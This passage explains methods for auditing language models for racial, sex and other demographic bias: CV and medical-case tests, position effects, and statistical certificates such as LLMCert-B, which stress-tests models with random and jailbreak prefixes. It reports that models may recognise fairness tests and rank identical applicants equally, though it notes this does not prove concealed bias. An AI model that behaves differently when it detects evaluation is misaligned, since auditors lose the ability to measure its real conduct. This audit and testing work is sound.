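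Removing the name from a CV may not hide the candidate's race. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. *Beyond the Name* (2026) offers a careful design for such tests. Its 620 CVs differ only in a section of additional information, which signals ethnic background openly, through community activities, or more subtly. Each combination has two independently written texts, so testers can check whether a result depends on the wording, and each basic CV has a version with no ethnic signal.

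Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups. The models always ranked them equally. When they were later asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% when the applications also differed in quality. But the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Sending each version in a separate session keeps the model from seeing the comparison, although an artificial-looking prompt may still reveal the test.

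Irrelevant features of the prompt can matter as much as the sensitive attribute. In the same study, candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places in the ranking. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference to the racial gap. The first analysis had suggested a large effect only because the Black and white names had appeared on different applications, so a tester should check that every group receives the same applications.

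The choice of model and settings can matter far more than a patient's race or sex. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on medical cases. They found no racial or sex difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the full set of comparisons. But the share of responses giving the same reference patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the configuration. Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration an organisation uses and, where the software allows it, giving both versions of a case the same random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. Sharing a seed can remove some of the chance variation between the responses.

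### Statistical certificates

Repeated sampling can support a limited certificate. Chaudhary and colleagues developed LLMCert-B, which estimates how often a model responds without bias to random variations of one set of prompts. The prompts differ only in a demographic detail, such as a person's gender. The method draws a random piece of text, adds it to the beginning of every prompt in the set, and collects the responses. An automatic detector then checks whether the responses show bias. After 50 draws, a standard statistical formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

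Some of the added texts were random strings, and others came from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On 250 sets of prompts about professions, Mistral-7B gave unbiased responses 100% of the time without added text. With random mixtures of jailbreaks, the average certificate bounded the probability of an unbiased response between 22% and 42%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the range was 92% to 100%. These models are old, but the method works on newer ones because it needs only their responses. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for certifying language-model systems, also covers counterfactual bias.

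With 50 draws, the lower limit can't exceed about 93%, even if every response is unbiased. Raising it to 99% takes at least 367 draws, all with unbiased responses. The certificate also depends on the detector, which matched human judgements of bias in 76% of cases for the prompts about professions. The certificate covers random draws from the chosen distribution, so it doesn't rule out a rare addition that produces a biased response.

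LLMCert-B looks for stereotypes and other differences in text. A lender couldn't apply it to loan decisions simply by counting any difference between two answers as bias, because a model that approved both Emily and Lakisha 60% of the time would still give them different answers in 48% of draws. A certificate for decisions should instead put an upper limit on the gap between the approval rates. The earlier test with 400 runs of each version does this, showing with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 23 points. To certify a gap of no more than 5 points when the rates are near 50%, the tester needs about 770 runs of each version, and that is enough only if the observed gap is close to zero.

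Such a certificate covers only the prompts tested. Unlike a correct FairProof certificate, it doesn't cover untested neighbours, so no number of runs with the names Emily and Lakisha can guarantee how the model will treat another name.
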